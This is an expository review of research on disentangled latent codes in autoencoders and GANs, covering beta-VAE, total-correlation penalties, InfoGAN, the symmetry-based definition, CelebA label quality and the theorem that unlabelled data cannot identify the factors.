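# Disentangled latent codes, attribute editing and the interpretability of generative models

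## What does it mean for a latent code to be disentangled?

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks that learn to compress data and restore it. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that list alone. A colour photograph of a face at 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, while its code might have 32. Training compares each rebuilt image with the original and adjusts both networks to reduce the difference. The code therefore comes to hold the information that helps most with rebuilding, such as head angle or hair colour, but this basic procedure doesn't determine which number holds what. Hair colour may be spread across all 32 numbers. Most research on this problem uses variational autoencoders (VAEs), whose encoder gives a probability distribution over codes for each image. The mean of that distribution usually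 serves as the code.

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) sets out the assumption behind this research that a few underlying quantities take their values first and the image then follows from them. These quantities are called factors, and examples include the size of an object and the pose of a head. An attribute is a factor that people have named and labelled, such as blond hair or smiling. An axis is one coordinate of the code, such as the seventh number in a code of 32. A direction is any vector in the space of codes and can combine any number of axes, for example by raising the seventh number by one and lowering the twelfth by a half. A code is disentangled when each axis responds to at most one factor, and entangled otherwise.

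A latent traversal is a row of images decoded from a latent code as one axis changes step by step and the others stay fixed. If only the smile changes along the row, that axis appears to control the smile.

An attribute edit changes a code, or a label given to the decoder, to alter one attribute of an image, for example by turning brown hair blond. The change may follow a direction that mixes many axes, so an edit can alter only the intended attribute even if no single axis controls that attribute alone.

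### Data sets with and without known factors

Checking whether an axis matches a factor requires knowing the factors, so much of the evidence comes from images that a computer generated from known ones. For *dSprites*, Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) generated small white shapes on a black background from six factors: colour, shape, size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. Colour has only one value, so five factors vary (three shapes, six sizes, 40 orientations and 32 positions in each direction). Every combination occurs exactly once, which gives 737,280 images and makes the factors independent, so knowing a sprite's size doesn't help predict its position. Matthey and colleagues call the data set a "unit test", a programmer's term for a check of one narrow function, and success on it is similarly narrow evidence that a method works.

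*3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) released Shapes3D, whose images show a coloured object in a simple room. Its six factors are the hues of the floor, wall and object (ten values each), the object's size and shape, and the orientation. Every combination again occurs once, giving 480,000 images. MPI3D applies the same design to 1,036,800 laboratory photographs of a robotic arm with an object. Its seven factors are the object's colour, shape and size, the camera height, the background colour, and the arm's two degrees of freedom. Two rendered versions, one crude and one realistic, share those factors.

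Nothing comparable exists for faces. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) introduced CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 photographs of some ten thousand celebrities. A professional labelling company gave each photograph 40 yes/no labels, including blond hair, eyeglasses, smiling and young. These attributes fall well short of a full list of factors, since no label records the lighting, the background or the pose of the head.

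The CelebA labels are also less reliable than their wide use suggests. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label 1,000 of the images. They agreed at least 95% of the time on only 12 of the 40 attributes. They differed on eyeglasses in 3 images, on blond hair in 101, on smiling in 141 and on young in 169. For high cheekbones, pointy nose and oval face, they agreed about as often as chance would predict. The supplied labels contain many errors even for the 12 attributes with high agreement. Of 500 images labelled bald, the two annotators jointly judged 43% to be mislabelled.

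In the same audit, Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in CelebA and checked whether both copies had the same label. For high cheekbones, the labels conflicted in only 343 pairs, or about 7%, even though the audit's own annotators disagreed on 512 of 1,000 images. The labelling company seems to have applied a fairly consistent rule, but an outsider can't work out that rule from the words "high cheekbones". A model trained on those labels could learn the rule well, and people who relied on the attribute's name could still find its output confusing.

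### The idea before variational autoencoders

The goal of disentanglement predates the term. In *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, Schmidhuber (1992) looked for what Horace Barlow and colleagues had called a factorial code in 1989. The symbols in such a code are statistically independent and the input can be recovered from them, so the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its symbols.

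In Schmidhuber's method, each unit of the code has a separate predictor network that learns to predict the unit's value from all the other units. If yᵢ is the unit's value and Pᵢ the prediction, the predictors adjust their weights to minimize the sum of (Pᵢ − yᵢ)², while the coding units adjust theirs to maximize it. A unit is hard to predict only if it carries information that the others do not. Schmidhuber stressed that the experiments were tiny. With 16 input patterns and four units, one version of the method found a factorial code in one run out of ten, and another version, with a more compact input format, did so in nine out of ten. When the code had more units than the patterns needed, the extra units often settled on a constant value.

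People want each part of a disentangled code to represent a single factor, and independence between the parts does not guarantee this. Suppose that images show a square or an ellipse, on the left or on the right, with all four cases equally likely. One code uses the first digit for shape and the second for side. Another also uses the first digit for shape, but its second digit is 1 for a square on the left or an ellipse on the right, and 0 otherwise. Both codes allow the picture to be recovered, and both are factorial, because knowing one digit does not help in guessing the other. But only the first code uses each digit for a single factor. In Schmidhuber's runs with equally likely patterns, any one-to-one assignment of patterns to binary codes satisfied the criterion, including scrambled ones like the second code.

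Two decades later, the goal had become to separate the factors of variation themselves. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) uses the example of face images, where identity can affect the pixels more than expression does, even when the task depends on expression. The usual remedy was to use features that are invariant to the irrelevant factors. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) argued that this discards too much, because we can't know in advance which factors a later task will need. They advised separating as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical. For a video of people, that means representing each person's identity, action and pose relative to the camera separately.

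### Three properties under one word

That advice does not specify what "separate" requires of the code. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, sort the older intuitions into three properties. Modularity means that each axis encodes at most one factor. Compactness means that a single axis encodes each factor. Explicitness means that a linear map, in effect a weighted sum of the axes, recovers the values of all the factors. Other authors call these properties disentanglement, completeness and informativeness.

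A toy example shows how a code can have some of these properties and lack others. Let an object have a size s and a position p, each a whole number from 0 to 9. Every code in the table preserves both numbers exactly.

| Code | One factor per axis | One axis per factor | Weighted sum recovers both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (s, p) | yes | yes | yes |
| (s, p, p³) | yes | no | yes |
| (s with its ten values shuffled, p) | yes | yes | no |
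| (10s + p), a single number | no | yes | no |
| (s + p, s − p) | no | no | yes |

The last row matters most for image editing. Moving along either axis changes both size and position, so the code is entangled along its axes. But it still has a size direction, because raising both numbers by the same amount changes size without changing position.

Higgins and colleagues report that everyone agrees on modularity, so this report counts a code as disentangled if each axis responds to at most one factor. Researchers disagree about compactness, which concerns whether each factor should have only one axis. Most descendants of the beta-VAE, a VAE with a strengthened penalty on its codes, assume one axis per factor, as do most of the scores used to evaluate them, but many other methods allow several. Bengio and colleagues had already noted that some factors, such as an object's position in space,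 need a group of numbers. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) instead emphasizes that factors should be easy to read out with a simple map, ideally one that depends on only a few elements of the code. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) likewise calls for each factor to be represented in "just a few dimensions".

In 2020, Locatello and colleagues reported that no formal definition was widely accepted. They offered instead the intuition that a change in one factor should change one factor of the representation. Taken literally, that condition admits the single number 10s + p, since changing the size s alone changes only one axis. They surely did not intend this, but it shows how easy it is to confuse "one factor per axis" with "one axis per factor" in ordinary prose.

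### A rival definition from symmetry

Higgins and colleagues propose talking about changes instead of factors. Their example is a grid with one object, which can step left, right, up or down and can step around a colour wheel. An object that leaves the grid on one side comes back on the opposite side. These steps are symmetries of this world in the sense that they leave the object the same object. They fall into three families that do not interfere with each other: horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes.

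A code is then disentangled if it divides into separate parts, one for each family, such that a change from one family alters its own part and no other. The changes in the code must also mirror the changes in the world. If w is a state of the world, g a change and f(w) the code of the picture of that state, the condition is

g · f(w) = f(g · w).

Moving the object and then encoding the picture must give the same code as encoding first and then making the matching move in the code.

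Under this definition, a part may have any number of axes, so compactness is no longer a requirement. Colour on a wheel naturally takes two axes, because a point that travels round a circle needs two coordinates if its first and last positions are to be neighbours. The axes inside a part also need not line up with anything. If horizontal and vertical moves count as one family, "position", then any rotation of the two position axes is equally good, although a traversal along one of the rotated axes would show the object sliding diagonally. Rotations in three dimensions do not split into three independent families, because turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then about another gives a different result when the order is reversed. Under this definition, no code can disentangle these rotations from each other, though it can still keep rotation separate from colour.

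Higgins and colleagues trained a VAE variant on pictures of the grid. To a good approximation, the model gave each of the three families its own axis, but it did not preserve the wrap-around.

The definition does not supply the list of families. The mathematics permits divisions that mix position with colour, and Higgins and colleagues take the natural division as given, suggesting that an agent might discover it by acting in the world. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argues that such interaction is necessary. The definition is also hard to apply to faces. Mathematical symmetries must apply in every state and be reversible, which is why the grid wraps around. The largest heart in dSprites has no larger size to move to, and it is hard to say what group of changes "older" or "blonder" would belong to. *Symmetry-Based Representations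 for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) still explains the definition with an object's position and size. For portraits, the older vocabulary of factors and attributes is vague but remains the workable one.

### What "interpretable" could mean here

Researchers often call a disentangled code interpretable. That claim bundles at least three statements, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

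1. Each axis controls one attribute. To test this, one changes an axis and measures everything that changes in the decoded image, including attributes that nobody meant to touch.
2. A person can name the axes and predict their effects. This is a statement about people, and it takes people to test it: they have to say beforehand what a change in the code will do to a picture they have not yet seen.
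3. The named axes account for what the model has learned. Here the test concerns the remainder, meaning whatever the model encodes or computes that the names leave out.

An axis can control a single attribute without having a predictable effect. In the third row of the table, one axis changes only size, but its values run in shuffled order, so a person who had seen two or three settings would guess the next one wrongly. Someone may also learn that an axis makes faces both older and greyer, and predict its effect every time, even though the axis can't change either attribute separately.

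The claim about what the model has learned is by far the strongest. A face code with 32 axes might have eight that each control one nameable attribute, while the other 24 carry lighting, background and whatever else is needed to rebuild the picture. Even naming all 32 would not explain how the decoder works. A smile lifts the cheeks and narrows the eyes, but labeling an axis "smile" does not describe how the decoder's weights produce those changes.

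## How are autoencoders trained to put one attribute on one axis?

Training can directly reward a model for giving each attribute its own axis only if someone has specified the attributes. Some models train on attribute labels, but the best-known disentanglement methods don't. They reward statistical properties that a disentangled code would plausibly have, especially independence between the axes. Most do this by changing the objective that a VAE maximizes.

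### The objective of a variational autoencoder

For an image x, the encoder of a VAE outputs two numbers per axis, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The model draws each coordinate of the code z from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the values drawn. Let q(z|x) be the distribution of codes that the encoder gives for x, and p(x|z) the probability that the decoder assigns to x when it receives z. Training maximizes the average over all images of

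E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The left-hand term is the reconstruction term. It is high when the decoder gives the original image a high probability, and in practice it is often just the negative squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. The right-hand term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. Here it measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior p(z), a fixed distribution that nearly always has independent axes, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The whole expression is a lower bound on the log probability that the model assigns to the image, which is too hard to compute directly.

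With normal distributions, the penalty for one image is the sum over the axes of

½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1).

An axis with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image adds nothing to the penalty, but it carries no information because its value is pure noise. If an image has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 on some axis, the penalty for that axis is 2.31. Once the standard deviation is small, halving it adds about 0.69. A precise axis therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty.

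Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, changed this objective by a single number. They started from a constrained problem, which was to rebuild the images as well as possible while keeping the penalty below some limit. The standard mathematical treatment of such problems turns the limit into a multiplier:

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

With β = 1, the β-VAE is an ordinary VAE. Higgins and colleagues expected values above 1 to help for two reasons. A higher β puts a tighter limit on how much information the code can carry, which favours an efficient code. It also keeps the code close to a prior with independent axes, so the code's own axes should be nearly independent. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) also describes β as a limit on how much information the code can carry.

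In Higgins and colleagues' traversals on CelebA, with β set to 250, head angle, emotion and hairstyle each changed along a separate axis. In an ordinary VAE, head angle changed together with emotion, glasses and gender. They used a β of 5 for images of chairs and 20 for computer-generated faces. The best value depends on the data and the network, and no formula gives it. They suggest choosing it with a disentanglement score, which requires some labels, or by looking at traversals. Looking at traversals needs no labels, but it relies on a person's idea of what counts as an attribute, which the method is supposed to work without.

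### What the penalty is made of

Why should a larger penalty separate attributes at all? Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, answered by splitting the penalty into three parts. Let q(z) be the distribution of codes over the whole data set, which is the average of q(z|x) over all images, and let q(zⱼ) be the distribution of values on axis j alone. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of q(z|x)/p(z), and this ratio is a product of three others:

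q(z|x)/p(z) = [q(z|x)/q(z)] × [q(z)/∏q(zⱼ)] × [∏q(zⱼ)/p(z)].

Taking logarithms and averaging over all images and their codes gives

average penalty = I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

I(x; z) is the mutual information between image and code, or how much knowing the code narrows down which image it came from. TC(z) is the total correlation, which measures how far the axes are from being independent and is zero when they are. The last part compares the distribution of values on each axis, taken alone, with the prior for that axis.

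The earlier example of four equally likely images, each with a square or an ellipse on the left or the right, shows how the parts trade off. The code has two binary digits, and the prior is two fair coin flips. The scrambled digit in the table is the earlier one that mixes shape with side. All amounts are in bits.

| Two-digit code | Information | Total correlation | Per-axis term | Whole penalty |
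|---|---|---|---|---|
| shape, side | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| shape, shape again | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| shape, always 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| shape, coin flip | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| shape, scrambled digit | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| coin flip, coin flip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The code in the top row and the code that repeats the shape both have a penalty of 2 bits, but the second records only half as much information, because it leaves out the side. So even the undivided penalty favours independent axes, since repeated information adds as much to the penalty as new information and doesn't help the decoder. But the code with the scrambled digit has the same figures as the code in the top row, so no weighting of the three parts can make training favour one over the other.

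The bottom row shows another limit, since its total correlation is zero because the code is pure noise. Kim and Mnih (2018) say of their own method in *Disentangling by Factorising* that low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient for separating independent factors, and that it is informative only if the code still holds enough information to rebuild the image.

### Pressing on total correlation alone

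The β-VAE multiplies all three parts by β, including the information that the decoder needs. Two groups independently proposed starting from an ordinary VAE and increasing only the weight of the total correlation. The β-TCVAE of Chen, Li and colleagues gives the total correlation weight β and the other two parts weight 1. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE subtracts γ · TC(z) from the ordinary VAE objective. Since the ordinary penalty already contains the total correlation once, the two objectives are the same when γ = β − 1, as *Variational Mutual Information Maximization Framework for VAE Latent Codes* (2020) notes.

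These methods differ in how they estimate the total correlation, which is hard to calculate because q(z) is an average over every image in the data set. For dSprites, an exact calculation for a single code would need 737,280 terms. A small random sample of images gives a poor estimate, because a code usually has a high probability only under the image that produced it, and the sample will probably leave that image out. Chen, Li and colleagues always include the source image and weight the sum to correct for this. Their estimate is still biased, but it needs no additional network.

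Kim and Mnih train a discriminator, a network that classifies its inputs into two groups. The procedure repeats these steps:

1. The encoder produces codes for a batch of 64 images.
2. It produces codes for another batch, and the program shuffles each axis of these separately. A shuffled code might have its first coordinate from one image and its second from another.
3. The discriminator learns to tell original codes from shuffled ones. Its output D(z) is the estimated probability that z is an original.
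4. The encoder and decoder adjust their weights to improve the VAE objective and to make the original codes harder to tell from shuffled ones.

Shuffling leaves the spread of values on each axis unchanged but destroys any link between axes. Suppose one axis holds an object's size and another holds size plus position. Original codes never pair the largest size with a very low value on the other axis, whereas shuffled codes sometimes do, and the discriminator can pick up on such pairs. The estimate of the total correlation is the average over original codes of

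log [D(z) / (1 − D(z))].

If the discriminator can't distinguish the two groups, D(z) is ½ everywhere and the estimate is zero. If it gives every original code a probability of 0.9, the estimate is log 9, or about 2.2. On dSprites the estimate was consistently too low, but the true total correlation still fell throughout training, and fell further with a larger γ, so the estimate was good enough to guide training.

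Kim and Mnih compared FactorVAE and β-VAE on dSprites using their own disentanglement score, which has a maximum of 1. At about the same reconstruction error, the best average over ten runs was around 0.82 for FactorVAE and 0.73 for β-VAE. Both models could find horizontal position, vertical position and size, but had trouble with orientation and shape. On Shapes3D, the two models' best average scores were similar, and FactorVAE's reconstruction error was about 1.5% lower. Singling out the total correlation therefore gives a moderate gain on these data sets.

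β-TCVAE had a higher median disentanglement score than β-VAE, and models with lower total correlation tended to score better. Among runs that differed only in their random starting point, the better half scored relatively well, but the other half could still score poorly. Locatello and colleagues later studied this dependence on chance in about 14,000 models.

Researchers still disagree about the information term. Kim and Mnih argue that penalizing it more than a VAE does may be neither necessary nor desirable. Others think that limiting information is what makes a code compact and disentangled. Chen, Li and colleagues removed the information penalty and saw no significant difference in performance, which suggests that it had little effect, at least in their setting. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025), which builds on the β-TCVAE, still calls the term's role in disentangling controversial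 and works only on the total correlation.

### Two adversarial routes

A discriminator can also shape a code without any KL penalty. *Adversarial Autoencoders* (Makhzani et al., 2015) trains an ordinary autoencoder in two alternating phases. In one phase, the encoder and decoder reduce the reconstruction error. In the other, a discriminator learns to distinguish the encoder's codes from random samples of a chosen prior, and the encoder then learns to produce codes that look more like those samples. Because this discriminator compares codes with the prior, it also responds when a single axis has the wrong spread of values, whereas FactorVAE's discriminator compares codes with shuffled codes and responds only to dependence between axes.

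Of the three parts in the split, the adversarial autoencoder penalizes total correlation and the individual axes' mismatch with the prior, but not information. If the prior has independent axes and the distribution of codes matches it perfectly, the total correlation is zero. The prior can be any distribution that a program can sample, including a mixture of ten clusters or a spiral. For handwritten digits and a code with two axes, Makhzani and colleagues found that the codes filled the shape of the prior, while those of a comparable VAE left empty patches.

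Kim and Mnih doubt that dropping the information term is wise. They point to a later model with the same objective, the PixelGAN autoencoder, whose developers found it crucial to add noise to the encoder's input. Such noise limits how much information the code can carry, so it may have had the same effect as the missing term.

InfoGAN reverses the order of an autoencoder. It draws a code at random, turns it into an image and then tries to recover the code from the image. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, built it on the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random numbers into images while a discriminator learns to tell these from real photographs. In an ordinary GAN, the random numbers can affect the image in any tangled way. Chen, Duan and colleagues set a few of them aside as a code c and call the rest noise, n for short. (They write z for it.)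 The generator G then gets an additional reward of λ times a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the image:

I(c; G(n, c)) ≥ E[log Q(c|x)] + H(c).

H(c) is the entropy of the code, which is constant here. Q is another network that receives the generated image x and estimates the code used to generate it. The reward is high when Q can recover the code, so the generator has to give c a visible effect. Q shares most of its layers with the discriminator and adds little computation.

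On handwritten digits, Chen, Duan and colleagues used one ten-category code and two continuous codes. The ten-category code came to select the digit, and it classified digits with 5% error once they had matched each category to a digit. The continuous codes controlled slant and width. On CelebA, they used ten codes with ten categories each, and some of these controlled head angle, glasses, hairstyle and emotion.

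The published images of computer-generated faces show that InfoGAN can find codes for head angle, elevation, lighting and face width, but they don't show that one model separated all four. Chen, Duan and colleagues used separate training settings for different attributes, and only lighting and width came from the same network. For each attribute, they also chose from five runs the one that looked most like earlier results from labelled data.

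When Kim and Mnih tested a more stable version of InfoGAN on dSprites, it scored low. Even in the best run, the continuous codes captured only size, and the code meant for shape held information about position. Kim and Mnih suspected that the network architecture was part of the problem. But the reward also allows such results, because it requires only that Q can recover the code from the image. A generator could meet that requirement by using one code for a mixture of slant and width and another code for a different mixture.

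### Why a VAE prefers some axes to others

VAEs can also mix several attributes on one axis, because their usual prior looks the same from every angle, like a round cloud of points. Suppose a code has separate axes for head angle, skin brightness and hair length. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, give a rotation of this code in which the first axis is 0.75 times head angle plus 0.25 times skin brightness plus 0.61 times hair length. If the decoder undoes the rotation before it draws the face, the images are as good as before, and the rotated codes fit the prior equally well. They prove that the general form of the VAE objective does not change under such rotations, so it does not favour the axes that a person could name.

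"Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)" traces the tendency of VAEs to align attributes with individual axes to a detail of the implementation. A VAE's encoder normally adds noise to each axis independently, which means the noise has a diagonal covariance matrix. Developers probably chose this for convenience, hence the "by Accident" in the title. As a result, the encoder can make some axes more precise than others but can't do the same for directions in between.

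Rolínek and colleagues show the effect with a decoder that turns two coordinates into three pixel values:

(x, y) → (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y).

Noise on x affects the pixels much more than noise on y. The expected squared error is 50σₓ² + 3σᵧ², where 50 = 4² + 3² + 5² and 3 = 1² + 1² + 1². When the model uses both axes with little noise, the KL penalty depends on the standard deviations almost entirely through their product, so a fixed penalty roughly fixes σₓσᵧ. The error is then smallest when x is precise and y is noisy, at 24.5 times the product. After a rotation of the code by 45 degrees, both axes have a large effect on the pixels (30.5 and 22.5 instead of 50 and 3), so neither can be noisy without harm, and the smallest possible error rises to 52.4 times the product. The VAE objective therefore favours the original code, although the rotated one carries the same information.

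The best rotation makes the effects of different axes perpendicular. This means that if one multiplies the change x causes in each pixel by the change y causes in the same pixel, the products add up to zero. In the example, a small further rotation would achieve this and lower the factor from 24.5 to about 23.1. Rolínek and colleagues prove that the same condition holds for a non-linear decoder, for small steps around each image, if one optimizes the noise and the rotation and keeps the other parts of the objective fixed. Principal component analysis (PCA), a classical compression method, also uses perpendicular directions. It takes the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. A VAE does something similar around each image.

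Rolínek and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the diagonal noise in a β-VAE's encoder with noise that could be correlated across axes, which makes the objective unaffected by rotation again. On dSprites, the average disentanglement score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. On synthetic data with a linear structure, it fell from 0.99 to 0.71. This is good evidence that the diagonal noise matters, since little else differed between the models. However, the original β-VAE's score of 0.33 on dSprites shows that diagonal noise is far from guaranteeing a disentangled code, even on images of small white shapes.

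The version of the adversarial autoencoder that Makhzani and colleagues tested lacks this mechanism because its encoder added no noise. With a rotationally symmetric prior, one could rotate the codes freely without changing the reconstruction or the match to the prior.

### Axes follow variance

On this account, the axes depend on how much the image changes and in which pixels, not on human concepts. If the attributes in a data set change the pixels by different amounts and in perpendicular directions, the axes can line up with the attributes. If two attributes have equally strong effects, the linear version of the argument gives no reason to prefer axes that match the attributes over axes that mix them. And if two attributes usually change together in the photographs, the direction of greatest variation may well combine them.

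Some published axes for faces combine attributes. Higgins and colleagues present one CelebA axis as a discovered factor, but it runs from an elderly man to a younger woman. Because it changes age and gender together, it is a single factor only in a statistical sense. Chen, Li and colleagues trained a β-TCVAE on CelebA and count 15 attributes that it learned without supervision, although a person named them afterwards. In that model, moustache and glasses shared one axis, and smile and shadow shared another.

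*PCA-VAE* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) relies on variance more explicitly. It puts a layer between encoder and decoder that performs PCA during training, so the axes are perpendicular and ordered by variance. Despite its name, the model has no KL penalty and minimizes only the reconstruction error. Lu and colleagues report that it produced axes for pose, lighting and "gender cues" on high-quality images of celebrity faces. This fits the view that nameable axes can arise from variance alone, without any term for disentanglement. But they measured only the quality of the reconstructed images, and the data set has no attribute labels, so the evidence for what the axes mean is visual.

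### The price of a high β

A stronger penalty leaves less information in the code. Higgins and colleagues expected this to produce poorer reconstructions and lose fine detail. Too strong a penalty also lowers disentanglement scores. Chen, Li and colleagues measured the mutual information gap (MIG), which is high when one axis carries much more information about a factor than any other axis does. It peaked at a β of about 4 for the β-VAE and about 6 for the β-TCVAE. At higher values, the β-VAE's penalty on information was too strong for the axes to remain useful, while the β-TCVAE was less affected.

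Vu, Wan and Wei (2026) analyse this decline in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, using a model simple enough for a proof. A few independent factors produce the data through a linear map plus random noise. The encoder and decoder are also linear maps with noise, and all the random quantities are normally distributed. The parameters at an optimum must satisfy a set of equations, and one can search for the optimum by applying these equations repeatedly. Vu and colleagues prove that for any β above 1 this process ends with an encoder that ignores its input. Apart from a bounded factor, n rounds divide the encoder's response to the data by βⁿ. With a β of 2, ten rounds shrink it about a thousandfold.

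The axes of an empty code are perfectly independent, but its MIG is zero because no axis carries information about any factor. It also has zero SAP, a score based on how much better the best axis predicts a factor than the second-best does. In simulations with 100 observed variables, five factors and ten axes, SAP fell to near zero once β exceeded 1. This happened with both the repeated equations and a standard optimizer, in 50 random starts for each setting.

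β-VAEs can work despite the theorem because it depends on a special feature of the linear model, a decoder that learns the full covariance of its own noise. Even with an empty code, such a decoder can describe the data distribution exactly by treating all the variation as noise. Each unit of information in the code then improves the reconstruction term by at most one unit but adds at least β units to the penalty, which makes the objective worse whenever β exceeds 1.

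Deep networks for images usually have a more restricted decoder that treats the pixels as independent once the code is given. Without a code, it can only output the average brightness of each pixel. One bit encoding whether a shape is on the left or the right may determine a hundred pixels that would otherwise each be equally likely to be black or white. That bit reduces the reconstruction error by a hundred bits, so it is worth keeping until β reaches about 100. The threshold of 1 therefore doesn't apply to these networks, but if β is large enough, encoding any information will still increase the total loss.

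Vu and colleagues found a similar pattern in deep networks. They trained convolutional VAEs with 15 axes on dSprites, Shapes3D and the real photographs of MPI3D, using β values from 1 to 256 and ten runs per setting. On all three data sets, MIG and SAP peaked at intermediate values of β and fell at higher ones. The decline was more gradual than in the linear model and most pronounced on MPI3D.

As a remedy, they add λ times the squared reconstruction error to the training loss. In the linear simulations, a positive λ kept the codes informative even at a β of 32. They trained the deep networks for 150,000 steps without the extra term and then 50,000 with it, to test whether it could restore information that the codes had already lost. At high β, the term improved both the reconstructions and the scores on all three data sets.

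Some of this improvement is expected, because the extra term partly undoes the increase in β. If the reconstruction term were already a squared error with a fixed weight, adding λ would be exactly equivalent to dividing β by a constant. The deep networks here use a different reconstruction term, so the equivalence is not exact, but the wider range of usable β values is still less of an achievement than it might seem. Vu and colleagues also acknowledge that keeping information in the code does not by itself align the axes with the factors that generated the data.

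## Can a model find the right axes without being told them?

Unlabelled images alone do not determine the right axes, however many images there are. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved that when the factors are independent, any disentangled code has infinitely many entangled alternatives that account for the images equally well. A model can still find the right axes if something other than the images favours them, such as the way its encoder adds noise. Experiments are needed to determine how often this happens.

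### Two codes for the same faces

Suppose that faces differ in only two factors: how much a person smiles, z₁, and how bright their hair is, z₂. The factors are independent, and each follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A decoder g turns the pair (z₁, z₂) into a picture. Now rotate the code by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2,  u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

Both new coordinates are normal with mean 0. The variance of each is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For quantities that are jointly normal, zero covariance means independence, so (u₁, u₂) has exactly the same distribution as (z₁, z₂). A second decoder h can undo the rotation before it draws the face:

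h(u₁, u₂) = g((u₁ + u₂)/√2, (u₂ − u₁)/√2).

A person with a broad smile and hair of average brightness might have the code (2, 0) in the original model. In the rotated model the same person has the code (1.41, 1.41), and both decoders draw the same picture. Given codes sampled from the prior, g and h also produce the same distribution of images. But each new axis changes both attributes. Raising u₁ by 1 raises the smile by 0.71 and lowers hair brightness by 0.71, while raising u₂ by 1 raises both by 0.71.

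A plain rotation works here because the cloud of codes is round. If both factors were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cloud would be a square, and a rotated square is easy to tell from an upright one. A flexible decoder can keep the square upright by bending the code as well as rotating it. This means replacing each value with the standard normal value at the same percentile, rotating, and converting back. The point (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1, 0), then (0.71, 0.71), then (0.76, 0.76). The new points still fill the square evenly, but each new axis mixes the two factors.

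The general theorem covers any two or more independent factors with a probability density. There are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, while almost everywhere

∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j.

A change in any single factor changes every coordinate of the new code. Locatello and colleagues note that Hyvärinen and Pajunen obtained similar results in 1999 for nonlinear independent component analysis, which aims to recover independent signals from a nonlinear mixture. The newer proof adds an explicit way to construct codes that are completely entangled with one another.

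### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out any method that recovers the factors of every possible data set from unlabelled images. More images wouldn't help, because the two models in the example generate the same distribution of images. A stronger penalty on total correlation wouldn't help either, since both codes already have a total correlation of zero. Any code a method returns is entangled with respect to at least one of the two models, and it is impossible to tell from the images which model produced them.

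A method can still succeed on particular data, but it needs an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit equally well. Locatello and colleagues stress that the model must favor certain axes and that those axes must also be correct for the data set. A VAE, for example, favors axes with perpendicular effects on the pixels. The proof by Locatello and colleagues assumes independent factors, though they expect a similar result for dependent ones.

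The rotated code still has a smile direction, just as the code (s + p, s − p) had a size direction, and someone who knows which faces are smiling can find it. (If the code is bent as well as rotated, the path that changes only the smile may be a curve.)

### Fourteen thousand models

A theorem about all possible data sets can't show how well a β-VAE does on a particular one, such as pictures of a robot arm. To measure this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 14,000 models for the 2020 version of their study. They compared six methods, including the β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE. A fourth, AnnealedVAE, starts with a tight limit on the information in the code and gradually loosens it. The other two penalize correlations between axes directly, DIP-VAE-I in the mean codes and DIP-VAE-II in the sampled codes.

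The researchers ran each method on eight data sets at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds per setting. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. The data sets included dSprites, Shapes3D, MPI3D and three harder versions of dSprites, one of which replaced the black background with patches of Munch's painting *The Scream*. All models had the same network architecture and ten axes, and the researchers fixed the settings in advance.

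The penalties mostly made the axes of the sampled codes less correlated, as intended. But for the β-VAE and β-TCVAE, a stronger penalty substantially increased the total correlation of the mean codes, which researchers usually work with. Only DIP-VAE-I, which penalizes correlation in the means themselves, kept it consistently low. Sampling noise can hide correlations between the means. Suppose the means on two axes have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9, and independent noise brings the total variance of each axis up to 1. The correlation between the sampled values is then only about 0.01.

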